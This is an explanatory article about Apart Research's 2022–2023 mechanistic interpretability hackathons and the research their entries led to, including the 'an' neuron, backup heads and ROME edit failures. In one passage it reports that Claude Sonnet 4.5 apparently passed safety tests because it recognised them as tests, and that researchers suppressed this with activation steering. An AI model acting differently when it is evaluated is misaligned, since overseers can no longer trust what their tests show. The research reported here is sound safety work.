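# Apart Research's mechanistic interpretability hackathons (Alignment Jam), 2022–2023

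## How the hackathons worked and what they were built on

Apart Research supports new AI safety research through a fellowship called Apart Lab and through weekend hackathons. Between November 2022 and July 2023, it ran four hackathons on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a trained neural network has learned. Small teams, online or at local sites, picked a question about a model's internals on Friday evening and submitted a written report about two days later.

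The four weekends were part of a longer series, the Alignment Jam. When its organisers announced an earlier event, the *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*, they wrote that they wanted to find out whether hackathons produce real research results, make participants more confident as researchers, and offer a scalable way into work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. New themes followed every month or so. Apart Research held a weekend on AI testing in December 2022 and another in March 2023 on governance, where teams wrote policy proposals instead of code.

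| Interpretability edition | Date |
|---|---|
| Interpretability Hackathon | November 11–13, 2022 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon | January 20–22, 2023 |
| Interpretability Hackathon 2.0 | April 14–16, 2023 |
| Interpretability Hackathon 3.0 | July 2023 |

The organisers gave the number 2.0 to the April weekend, although the January event came second and is sometimes taken for 2.0. They invited readers to the April event in *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits*, their write-up of the January projects. January's event was the fourth Alignment Jam overall, and April's was the seventh. July's was the tenth, according to the label on *Experiments in Superposition* by Thaman, Rigg and colleagues (2023).

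Mechanistic interpretability was a small, young field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the researcher Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Early work reverse-engineered image classifiers. By the end of 2022 most researchers had moved on to language models and had found a few recognisable mechanisms in them, but much remained unstudied. Nanda wrote in the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that he knew of nobody who had reverse-engineered the weights of even one interpretable neuron in a one-layer language model. A beginner could therefore hope to find something new using a small model that somebody else had already trained.

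### Two days, a report and five scores

The weekends opened on Friday evening, European time, with an introduction and a talk. Nanda gave the talk in November, and in April he was keynote speaker for the third time, according to *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*. People without a team then looked for one. Teams could have one to six members in November, two to six in January and one to five in April. They worked together in GatherTown, an online space where avatars walk between rooms, on the chat service Discord, or at a local site. Lausanne AI Alignment hosted the April site at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. In *AI safety Hackathon*, it promised food and drink all weekend and welcomed anyone who could only drop by for four hours.

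The organisers advertised 48 hours of research and provided starter code so that teams would not spend Saturday installing software. The submission page for the November event stayed open for about 44 hours (Alignment Jam, 2022), and the one for the January event for about 59 hours, until early Monday (Alignment Jam, 2023). The organisers announced the November awards on Sunday evening, after four hours of judging, and the April awards on Wednesday.

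Participants were the first reviewers. In November each received five assigned projects to rate before choosing others freely, a rule that kept people from rating only the entries they liked the look of. They scored every project on five criteria:

- ML safety: how well the team argues that its result informs long-term alignment and the understanding of neural networks
- Interpretability: whether the work gives the field a new method or an important finding
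- Novelty: whether the result is new and surprising
- Generality: whether the team tested its hypothesis on more than one or two prompts
- Reproducibility: whether others could rerun the experiments, ideally from documented code

In November, ML safety counted double, so it made up a third of the total weight. An entry with full marks on the other four criteria and two stars for safety would have tied with an entry that got four stars on everything. The January page listed the same criteria, except that the second was "mechanistic interpretability", and it gave no weights.

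Judges chose the prizewinners, whatever the star ratings. Nanda and Apart's Esben Kran judged in November, according to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, and Nanda judged in January. Their judgment mattered more as fewer people rated the entries. The page for Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* has 217 ratings for 25 November entries, nearly nine each. Poupart's January entry, *Iterative summarization interpretability*, received two, and the hosting site lowered its raw safety score from 3.5 to 2.858 because it had fewer ratings than the median project. Two ratings are too few for a reliable ranking, so an expert's reading of the reports was the more serious test. Before the April event, Apart's newsletter, *AI Safety Digest W14*, also advertised the chance of mentorship through Apart Lab for teams that did well.

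### How a transformer picks a word, and how to test one of its parts

Many of the entrants worked on transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and its successors. Take the prompt "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. At every token position that vector becomes the start of the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output:

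new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. In this prompt, some heads can carry the name "Anna" from the start of the sentence to its end. The MLP part processes each position separately, and researchers in this field usually call its hidden units neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Anna" is 3 higher than the logit for "Tom", then "Anna" is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

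If a researcher suspects that a particular head carries the name, the blunt test is ablation, which removes the head's contribution and measures how far the logit for "Anna" falls. The researcher can set the head's output to zero, replace it with the head's average output over many prompts, or substitute its output on a random prompt. Nanda, commenting on a January entry in *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits*, thought the average or random version the most principled. The head may never normally output zero, so a drop in performance could come from the strange input to later layers instead of the missing information.

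Ablation can also mislead, as researchers found on this task, known as indirect object identification. When they deleted an important head that GPT-2 Small uses for the task, a later head took over its role. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda used these "backup" heads to argue that deleting heads is a much worse technique than one would naively expect, because the fall in the logit understates what the head does in a normal run.

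Activation patching is more precise. The researcher writes a second prompt that differs in one respect, here "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Tom". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves the head's output, then runs the model on the second prompt with the saved output pasted in. Suppose the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom" is +3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, and the pasted output moves the second figure to −1. That one head has then restored two of the six points between the runs, a third of the gap. Since both prompts have the same grammar and names, the test isolates the information about who gave the bag to whom. A set of components that together carry out such a task is called a circuit.

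### The materials Nanda supplied

Nanda had worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, a pioneer of this kind of research. By February 2023, when the podcast AXRP (2023) broadcast an interview with Nanda, he was doing independent research and making teaching material for the field. That material was introduced at the hackathons in stages. In November there was a 90-minute talk on transformers and EasyTransformer, Nanda's Python library, which was renamed TransformerLens by January. It lets users load a GPT-style model, inspect its weights and internal values, and overwrite those internal values during a run, so an ablation or a patch takes a few lines of code.

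January's participants also had Neuroscope, a website that shows, for each neuron in several language models, the texts on which that neuron responds most strongly. These are its maximum activating examples. And they had the list of 200 problems, which grades each problem by difficulty:

- A: good for a beginner, perhaps a few days to two weeks of work after some preparation
- B: approachable for a beginner, but likely to take several weeks at least
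- C: harder or vaguer, up to an internship of two or three months
- D: ambitious, and only a rough idea so far

Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for the January event, condensed a longer introduction to fit a weekend. He advised participants to watch an hour-long video on transformers, skim the TransformerLens demonstration, and copy it into Google's Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on free graphics processors. He told them not to get drawn into technical set-up under any circumstances. They should then choose a problem that appealed to them and look things up only when stuck. Nanda expected them to make progress on any problem labelled A and perhaps on one labelled B.

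Nanda estimated that even a problem graded A might take two weeks, and the teams had two days. The guide therefore promised progress rather than solutions, and Nanda counted a weekend spent only on learning as a success. Most entries are best read as first results on questions that needed several times more time than the teams had.

The guide sorts suitable projects into six groups. Looking for learned features requires the least code. A participant reads the texts that most activate a neuron in Neuroscope, guesses what they have in common, and tests the guess by typing in new sentences. Algorithmic problems require more programming but offer the best chance of a complete answer. The team trains a small model on a task such as addition, where the correct output is known, and works out the method the model has learned.

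Work on toy language models, which have one to four layers, was closer to real research, and Nanda warned that nobody should expect to finish. Teams could also look for circuits in larger models. The easier way was to take a known circuit, such as the one for indirect object identification, and look for it in a model where nobody had checked. Other projects dealt with techniques and tools, for example by finding cases where a standard method fails or by automating part of the work.

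The last group, superposition, concerns how a network can store more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use those extra directions to store more features, with some interference when several are active at once. One neuron then takes part in several unrelated features, which makes it hard to interpret the texts that activate it most. Very small models are enough to study the effect, and they need not be transformers, so this group was easy to start on. Nanda cautioned, though, that it is easy to find an attractive result in a toy model that has no bearing on real ones.

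### What Nanda later kept and dropped

The list soon became outdated, and in July 2024 Nanda added a note to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. For example, it does not mention sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks designed to undo superposition by splitting a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sharkey, Chughtai and many co-authors, including Nanda, published a new list in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

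The working habits lasted better. In September 2025 Nanda was still telling newcomers to spend at most a month learning the bare minimum, then start on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He still listed activation patching and maximum activating examples among the first techniques to master. He thought people learn more about whether the work suits them from a weekend on a small project than from a stack of papers. He now also recommended using language models heavily for tutoring and programming and spending an hour reviewing every project, and he insisted more on scepticism, since a beginner who feels convinced of a result is often wrong.

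The aim changed much more. Nanda opened the quickstart guide with the hope of recovering a network's algorithms from its parameters, as one might recover source code from a compiled program. By 2025 Nanda thought the complete version of that project was basically doomed, because models seemed to have some structure that people can understand, plus a very large number of minor rules of thumb. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the change official for the team that Nanda had gone on to lead. The team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

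Nanda gave an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on test-like prompts and on ordinary ones, and subtracted it during the run. That seemed to suppress the recognition without anyone having to find a circuit, and they could test again. Nanda's team had also spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and learned little until it tried them on concrete tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than much simpler methods at detecting a concept the researcher already had in mind.

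Nanda still allows the kind of exploration that the hackathons encouraged, but limits it to about two weeks. A researcher on the team then looks for an objective task to show that the finding is true and useful. If that fails, the researcher tries another approach or another problem. The judging criteria of 2022 and 2023 did not require such a test. Even the ML safety score, which counted double in November, depended on how well a team argued that its result mattered.

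## November 2022: the first edition and its four winners

The first edition drew 147 signups, and about 70 people submitted 25 entries. They worked online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta, and the organisers gave out $2,200 in prizes, according to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*.

After the weekend, 28 people answered a survey. On average, their estimate of the chance that they would work on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%, and they rated their likelihood of recommending the event to friends interested in AI safety at 9 out of 10. They made up at most two-fifths of the people who submitted something and a fifth of those who signed up, and people who dropped out partway through probably did not respond. The survey is decent evidence that those who stayed to the end enjoyed the event, but it is weak evidence that the weekend changed anyone's career,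 because the respondents were already leaning towards the field and there was no comparison group.

### Foote: the shortest text that activates a neuron

Alex Foote, who entered alone, wanted to make maximum activating examples easier to read. These texts can be a thousand tokens long, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with the neuron. Foote's program took the core sentence from such a text and removed words one by one to find the shortest piece that still activated the neuron in a similar pattern and with similar strength. Foote called this piece a minimal activating example.

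The program then used BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides, to generate likely substitutes for each word, and measured the neuron's activation again on every variant. If the activation stays high, that indicates the neuron also responds to the substitute, while a loss of activation indicates that it depends on the original word.

One of Foote's two case studies was neuron 1794 in layer 3 of an eight-layer model. The text that activated it looks like the code for a figure link in a journal article. These are some of the variants:

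| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| `.](bjc201156f1){#fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1)fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1){#}` | 2.90 |
| `(bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.04 |
| `.](thumb){#fig1` | 0.02 |

The neuron hardly responds without the full stop and square bracket at the start, or when "thumb" replaces the figure's identifier. So it seems to depend on both the punctuation and something like that identifier, which is a much narrower guess than "links to figures".

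The high readings are weaker evidence than they appear. Nanda called it "totally meaningless" to cut or replace words after the peak, because the model is autoregressive and each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The activation at token 5, for example, depends only on tokens 0 to 5. Every text that scored 2.90 begins with `.](bjc201`, and the variants differ only after that. If the peak falls inside those shared characters, the calculation up to that point was the same each time, and the high readings are one observation repeated. The evidence about the neuron comes from the low readings, where the edit came early enough to change the peak.

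Nanda still liked the project, especially the automation, and offered to discuss building it into EasyTransformer. By April 2023 Foote had developed it much further in a workshop paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), with Nanda and the other judge, Kran, among the co-authors. The paper's method, "Neuron to Graph", drops all sentences after the peak token, for the reason Nanda had given. It also prunes in the opposite direction, starting with the peak token alone and adding the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.

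The next step scores how much each remaining token matters:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked / activation with the token present)

If masking a word cuts the activation from 2.0 to 0.4, its importance is 0.8, just above the team's threshold of 0.75. BERT then proposes substitutes for the important words only. The program then merges all the surviving texts into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the words that must come before them. Unimportant positions in the graph match any word. One neuron's graph had three unconnected pieces, for a Dutch phrase, an English one and a Swedish one, so a researcher could easily see that the neuron responded to unrelated things.

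Such a graph can also predict where its neuron will fire in a new text, so researchers can check the explanation. The team built each graph from ten of a neuron's top 20 texts and tested it on the other ten. In *Neuron to Graph*, a longer paper from May, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one graphics processor. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted firings that were right with the share of real firings that the graph predicted, and has a maximum of 1.

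The graphs had an average F1 of 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last, compared with 0.53 and 0.27 for a simple table of every token that had ever activated the neuron. They still describe the average neuron in the last layer poorly. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons responding to more abstract ideas, which can be worded in many ways, while the graph matches exact tokens. The test was also fairly easy, because it used only the texts that activate each neuron most and a model whose activation function, SoLU, is meant to make each neuron respond to one thing.

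The team could search the whole model because it had a graph for every neuron. It looked for graphs in which the same token appeared both as context and as trigger, and found a neuron that fires on repeated sequences of almost any kind. It also compared graphs and found 60 pairs of neurons with more than 90% overlap, including a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 with identical graphs.

Neither paper mentions the hackathon, but the connection to Foote's entry is easy to see. Both papers have the same lead author as the entry and use the same idea of pruning a text and then substituting words. Apart Research also describes its code for the method as including "input pruning and diversification", which is close to the wording of Foote's original abstract.

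### Backup heads, and backups for the backups

Lucas Jun Koba Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil studied backup heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had just found these in GPT-2 Small's 26-head circuit for indirect object identification, described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Three "name mover" heads in that circuit copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When Wang's team ablated all three, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%. They picked out the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four of these already looked much like name movers before the ablation.

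Wang and colleagues had ablated the heads by replacing their output with its average on sentences with three unrelated names. The backup behaviour might have been a reaction to that particular replacement, so Sato, Mukobi and Govil ablated the heads in several ways. They found similar backup behaviour each time. They also found that the backups have backups of their own, which appeared under the different kinds of ablation.

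Nanda found the "backup backup heads" hilarious and the most exciting part of the work. The entry did not explain why the backups react. Nanda wanted to know, for example, whether they respond to a specific direction in the ablated head's output, and whether they start attending to different words.

Researchers have since answered some of this in studies of what they call self-repair. They credit Wang and colleagues with discovering the effect, so the hackathon entry is better seen as an early study of it than as the source of the later work.

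Wang and colleagues had guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit.

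In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied heads in GPT-2 Small that lower a word's logit when earlier layers already predict it and it appears in the text. On the indirect object task, these heads normally lower the logit of the right name. Ablating the name movers leaves much less of a prediction to suppress, so the suppression weakens and the right name recovers some of its score, almost by accident. This mechanism explained 39% of the self-repair on the task. The backup heads work differently, and McDougall and colleagues did not find one mechanism that covered both.

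In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) went beyond this one task to study ordinary text and several model families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

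Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, which most researchers treated as a technicality. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model calculates its logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm enlarges everything that is left, including the other evidence for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they considered the figure rough.

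That finding qualifies the hackathon result. On the tokens where one head mattered most, the rescaling contributed to repair in about 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on random text, 99% when they used its average output and 100% when they used zero. Setting another head's output to zero could even raise the right token's logit, although the head had been helping. Backup behaviour may well appear under every kind of ablation, as Sato, Mukobi and Govil reported, but the amount measured depends on the kind of ablation used.

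Rushing and Nanda also saw the backup name movers moving names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. "Backup" may be the wrong word, since these may be ordinary name movers that are inactive on this task because earlier heads have already moved the name. If so, a chain of backups would make sense, because several heads in a row could do the same work. The forum post *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* describes something similar in a model that learns a task from its prompt. After the author ablated the heads in layers 10 and 11, heads in layer 13 became very active. The earliest layer at which the author could transfer the task to another run was then layer 14, and it became layer 16 when the author ablated layer 13 as well.

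### Loud facts: what ROME did to the Louvre

The third winning team, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Jochem Hölscher, tested Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing what a model has memorised. ROME makes a small, targeted change to the weights of a single MLP layer. It can make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, for example, without retraining.

The team first tested whether editing a fact also changed the model's output about what followed from that fact. As they had expected, it did not. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome did not then place it in Italy, and after the edit "Michelle Obama is married to Trump" it did not complete the reverse statement with her name.

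Editing the model to place the Louvre in Rome had a worse side effect, which the team called "loud facts". Any mention of the museum could then make the model answer "Rome" to an unrelated question. For example, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

ROME's developers had tested for side effects with a measure called specificity. Their benchmark, CounterFact, checks facts close to the edited one. For the Louvre, these would be the locations of other things in Paris, and the model passes a prompt if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". But such a prompt does not mention the Louvre, so it does not trigger the loud fact. The test also compares only those two words. In another example, mentioning the Louvre raised the logit of "Vatican", which this comparison cannot detect.

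Nanda thought this a clever minimal example of a hole in the metric. He suspected it is much easier to make a model perform one edit in one way, while breaking it elsewhere, than to change a fact cleanly. But he rated ROME's metrics above those in other papers. *But is it really in Rome?*, a separate post on the forum LessWrong, also reports tests of the method's limitations, mostly on GPT-2.

Nanda hoped that the team would publish, and in 2023 Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues published *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, a paper for the ACL conference. In the acknowledgements, they state that they ran the first versions of the experiments at the hackathon, and they thank Hölscher for working on them there. Kran was again a co-author.

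The paper turns the Barack Obama example into a systematic test, CounterFact+. It puts the edit in front of each old prompt, as in "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The researchers used it to test ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), and a simple baseline that fine-tunes one layer within tight limits. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model still preferred the correct answer, for the two larger of the three models tested.

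| Model and editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited rows are needed to interpret the others, because CounterFact+ puts the wrong answer into the prompt itself, which the original "Louvre is cool" example did not do. Language models tend to repeat words they have just seen, and even unedited GPT-J lost 20 points. With ROME it lost 46, so about 26 points remain after subtracting the effect of the prompt. The same subtraction leaves 22 points for MEMIT and 5 for fine-tuning. This correction is crude, because an edit might also make a model more sensitive to the extra sentence, but the gap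 between the methods is large.

On CounterFact, ROME or MEMIT matched or beat fine-tuning on all three models, but on the new test, CounterFact+, fine-tuning came first on all three. However, fine-tuning's edits hold up less well when a question is rephrased, so it isn't necessarily the better editing method overall.

To catch cases such as "Vatican", Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unedited model's probabilities for the next token, P, and the edited model's, Q:

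divergence = sum over all tokens w of P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

The divergence is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the edit changes them more. On GPT-J, the divergence on the new prompts was about five times as high as on the old ones for ROME, almost eleven times as high for MEMIT, and 1.6 times as high for fine-tuning.

This second measure, the divergence, compares the edited model with the same model before the edit, which avoids a problem with tests that compare the edited model's answers with the correct ones. If a model never knew a fact, a wrong answer after the edit is no sign of damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) criticises such tests. On a sample from ZsRE, another common dataset, Llama 3's own answers agreed with the official answers only about 33% of the time.

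Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found in *Rebuilding ROME* that irregularities in ROME's implementation caused some edits to make a model collapse. Their corrected version stopped the collapse, even over long series of edits, and disturbed unrelated facts less. However, they were studying a different failure, and CounterFact+ tested only one edit at a time.

### Connect Four and some of the other entries

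The fourth winning team, Amir Sarid, Bary Levy, Dan Barzilay, Edo Arad, Itay Yona and Joey Geralnik, trained a neural network to play Connect Four, a solved game with fairly simple rules for perfect play. They then looked inside the network for concepts from those rules.

They used a technique called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects examples (here, board positions) that show a concept and examples that do not, then trains a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives a direction that represents the concept. The researcher can then test whether moving the activations in that direction would change the network's output.

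The team reported detecting both simple and complex concepts, and said this helped them play better against the network. Nanda liked the idea of a small, solved problem but did not think they had made much progress, and suspected that TCAV was hard to apply. The detection result should be treated with caution because the network receives the whole board, so a classifier may be able to read a concept from its activations even if the network never learned to use it. Running the same classifier on an untrained network would be a good check.

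One team that did not win used interpretability methods to study why Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, repeats itself when a recording ends in silence. Another altered small patches of the image in an Atari game to change what a trained agent did. A third, whose entry is listed on Apart Research's submission page, looked at indirect object identification in a retrained version of GPT-2 Small.

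## January 2023: a neuron for the word "an" and three other winners

The January weekend took place online and at 11 local sites, more than twice as many as in November, but it produced 15 entries, down from 25. The organisers again gave out $2,200, and Nanda chose the four winners. Thirteen of the 15 teams told Alignment Jam that they wanted, or might want, to work towards publishing their project. The organisers evidently did not enforce the limit of two to six people per team, since one winner entered alone and another team had nine members.

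### From an apple tree to neuron 892

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The correct article depends on the next word, but the model outputs one token at a time, so it outputs the article before that word.

They first needed a prompt on which the model's top prediction was " an" (the space is part of the token). They could not find one for GPT-2 Small, so they moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. With this model, "I climbed up the apple tree and picked" gave " an" a probability of 64% when a similar sentence about picking a pear came first. Without that sentence, continuations such as "up" were more likely. For the contrasting prompt, they changed "apple" to "lemon", which makes " a" the right answer.

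To see where the two articles part ways, they used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into logits as if that layer were the last. The logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" jumped after the MLP in layer 31. They then turned to activation patching, saving each layer's output on the apple prompt and pasting it into a run on the lemon prompt. They measured the effect as a share of the gap between the two runs:

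relative recovery = (patched difference − lemon difference) / (apple difference − lemon difference)

Each "difference" is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", so 0% means the patch changed nothing and 100% means it closed the whole gap.

Two MLP layers stood out, layer 0 and layer 31. Layer 0 matters for nearly everything GPT-2 Small does, and Nanda's best guess is that it extends the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector. The prompts differ only in the name of the fruit, so restoring an early representation of that word should restore much of the answer. Patching layer 31 recovered 49%.

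Miller and Neo then patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time, which works because neurons in the same MLP layer do not affect one another. Neuron 892, one of 5,120 in the layer, recovered 50% of the gap by itself. This was slightly more than the whole layer recovered, because the other neurons together pushed very slightly towards " a". Miller and Neo did not know where the rest of the gap came from, but suggested that a later MLP layer might add to the logit of " a" on the lemon prompt, whatever happens in layer 31.

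### What the weekend showed and what the February post added

The weekend entry relied mainly on patching. Neo's page for it, *We Discovered An Neuron*, describes the neuron as "largely responsible" for predicting " an", which is strong wording given that the patching accounted for half of a gap on one pair of prompts. Nanda found the patching convincing and the rest of the evidence weaker.

One of the weaker tests reversed the sign of the neuron's activation, which the entry called ablation. Nanda objected that ablation means setting a value to zero. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, never outputs strongly negative values, so a large negative activation might break the model simply because later layers do not normally receive one. Miller and Neo had also pointed out that the residual stream aligned closely with the neuron's input weights. But the model calculates the activation from that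 alignment, so this only restated that the neuron was active. Nanda wanted to see how the neuron behaved on other text and which logits it raised directly.

In February 2023 Miller and Neo published a longer version with both of these and without the reversed sign. They ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model and grouped the positions by the activation of neuron 892, in intervals of 0.2. For each group they calculated how often " an" was the top prediction. The share rose with the activation, with some noise, and above an activation of about 10, " an" was almost always the top prediction.

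The token " an" occurred 12,000 times, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. Miller and Neo concluded that the model predicts " an" too rarely, but this does not follow from these counts alone. If " an" has a 20% chance of coming next at each of 60,000 positions, it will occur about 12,000 times, and a model with perfectly accurate probabilities might never rank it first.

This larger test also shows only that the neuron's activity correlates with the prediction. To measure how much the model depends on the neuron in ordinary text, the researchers would have had to ablate it there.

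For the effect on the logits, Miller and Neo introduced a measure they called congruence. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds its activation times a fixed list of output weights to the residual stream. GPT-2 later obtains each token's logit from the dot product of the stream and that token's embedding, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Leaving aside later layers and the final rescaling, the neuron's contribution is therefore:

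contribution to a token's logit = activation × (output weights · token embedding)

Congruence is the part in brackets. If a neuron has a congruence of 0.5 with a token and an activation of 10, it raises that token's logit by 5. Neuron 892 had by far the highest congruence with " an" of any neuron in the model. It was also congruent with "An", " An" and "an".

Miller and Neo then used congruence to look for other neurons that predict a single token. Their first search found neuron 1921 in layer 28, for " though", but its activation matched that prediction poorly because the neuron also promotes " however". They then required the neuron and token to be each other's best match, and ranked the pairs by how far each was ahead of its runner-up. In the top five pairs, the neuron's activation closely matched the prediction of its token. They did not claim that this would hold further down the list,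 since attention heads or several less congruent neurons might also predict a token.

These findings don't explain what activates neuron 892. When a reader asked, Miller and Neo looked briefly and found that the residual stream began to align with the neuron's input weights from about layer 16, with no single layer responsible. Those weights are also congruent with " an", so the neuron seems partly to amplify a prediction that earlier layers have already started. Miller and Neo did not establish how those layers anticipate a noun beginning with a vowel, and said they had no full answer to their original question.

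### Objections from readers

One reader asked why they had used the dot product instead of cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The length of a neuron's output weights can be arbitrary. For example, the activation function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a model that uses it, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the model's behavior, but it halves the neuron's congruence with every token.

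Miller and Neo replied that length matters. If two equally active neurons point in the same direction, the one with output weights 100 times as large has 100 times the effect on the logit. They accepted that the input weights matter too, and suggested scaling congruence by their size. Another reader noted that GPT-2 uses GELU, so larger output weights can't be traded exactly for smaller input weights. However, GELU is almost a straight line for large positive inputs, so the trade nearly works for a strongly active neuron. Congruence is a good guide to which tokens a given neuron promotes, because any rescaling affects all of them equally, but it is less reliable for comparing neurons.

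Another reader thought Miller and Neo might have tried many simple tasks and reported the one that worked, and Nanda had also asked how many things they had tried. They answered that "a" versus "an" was the first thing they looked at, and that they kept going because they found a single neuron. That is a fair answer to the charge of picking a convenient task. They agreed that patching showed only how much the neuron mattered on that prompt and said they had added the larger dataset and the output weights for that reason, but the causal evidence still comes from one pair of prompts.

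### The neuron in the light of the 2026 research

Nanda had not seen anyone seriously patch individual neurons before and was surprised that it worked so cleanly. Because of superposition, many researchers expected few neurons to have one clear function, so the "an" neuron looked like a lucky find.

The "an" neuron looks less exceptional now. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that make the next token more or less likely to come from a particular set, as the " though" and " however" neuron does. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and finds that roughly 90% of these cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and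 another 7% have two related jobs.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one thing. Miller and Neo had already run into that difficulty. The " though" neuron does one thing if introducing a contrast counts as one thing, and at least two if each word counts separately.

The closest parallel to their method comes from Anthropic's fellows programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what a neuron adds to the output and the texts that activate it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Neuron 892 is similar, since it responds to whatever token comes before " an". Nanda had told Miller and Neo that their summary undersold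 the result by making it sound as if the neuron reacted to "an" rather than predicted it.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Their results suggest that it is ordinary for a neuron to be readable, as neuron 892 is, but unusual for one neuron to account for so much of a prediction.

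Even if individual neurons are readable, a model may use too many of them for anyone to explain one prediction in full. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group writing as inneratom-ai, then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000, although the largest needed a smaller share of its total.

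### A circuit for gendered pronouns

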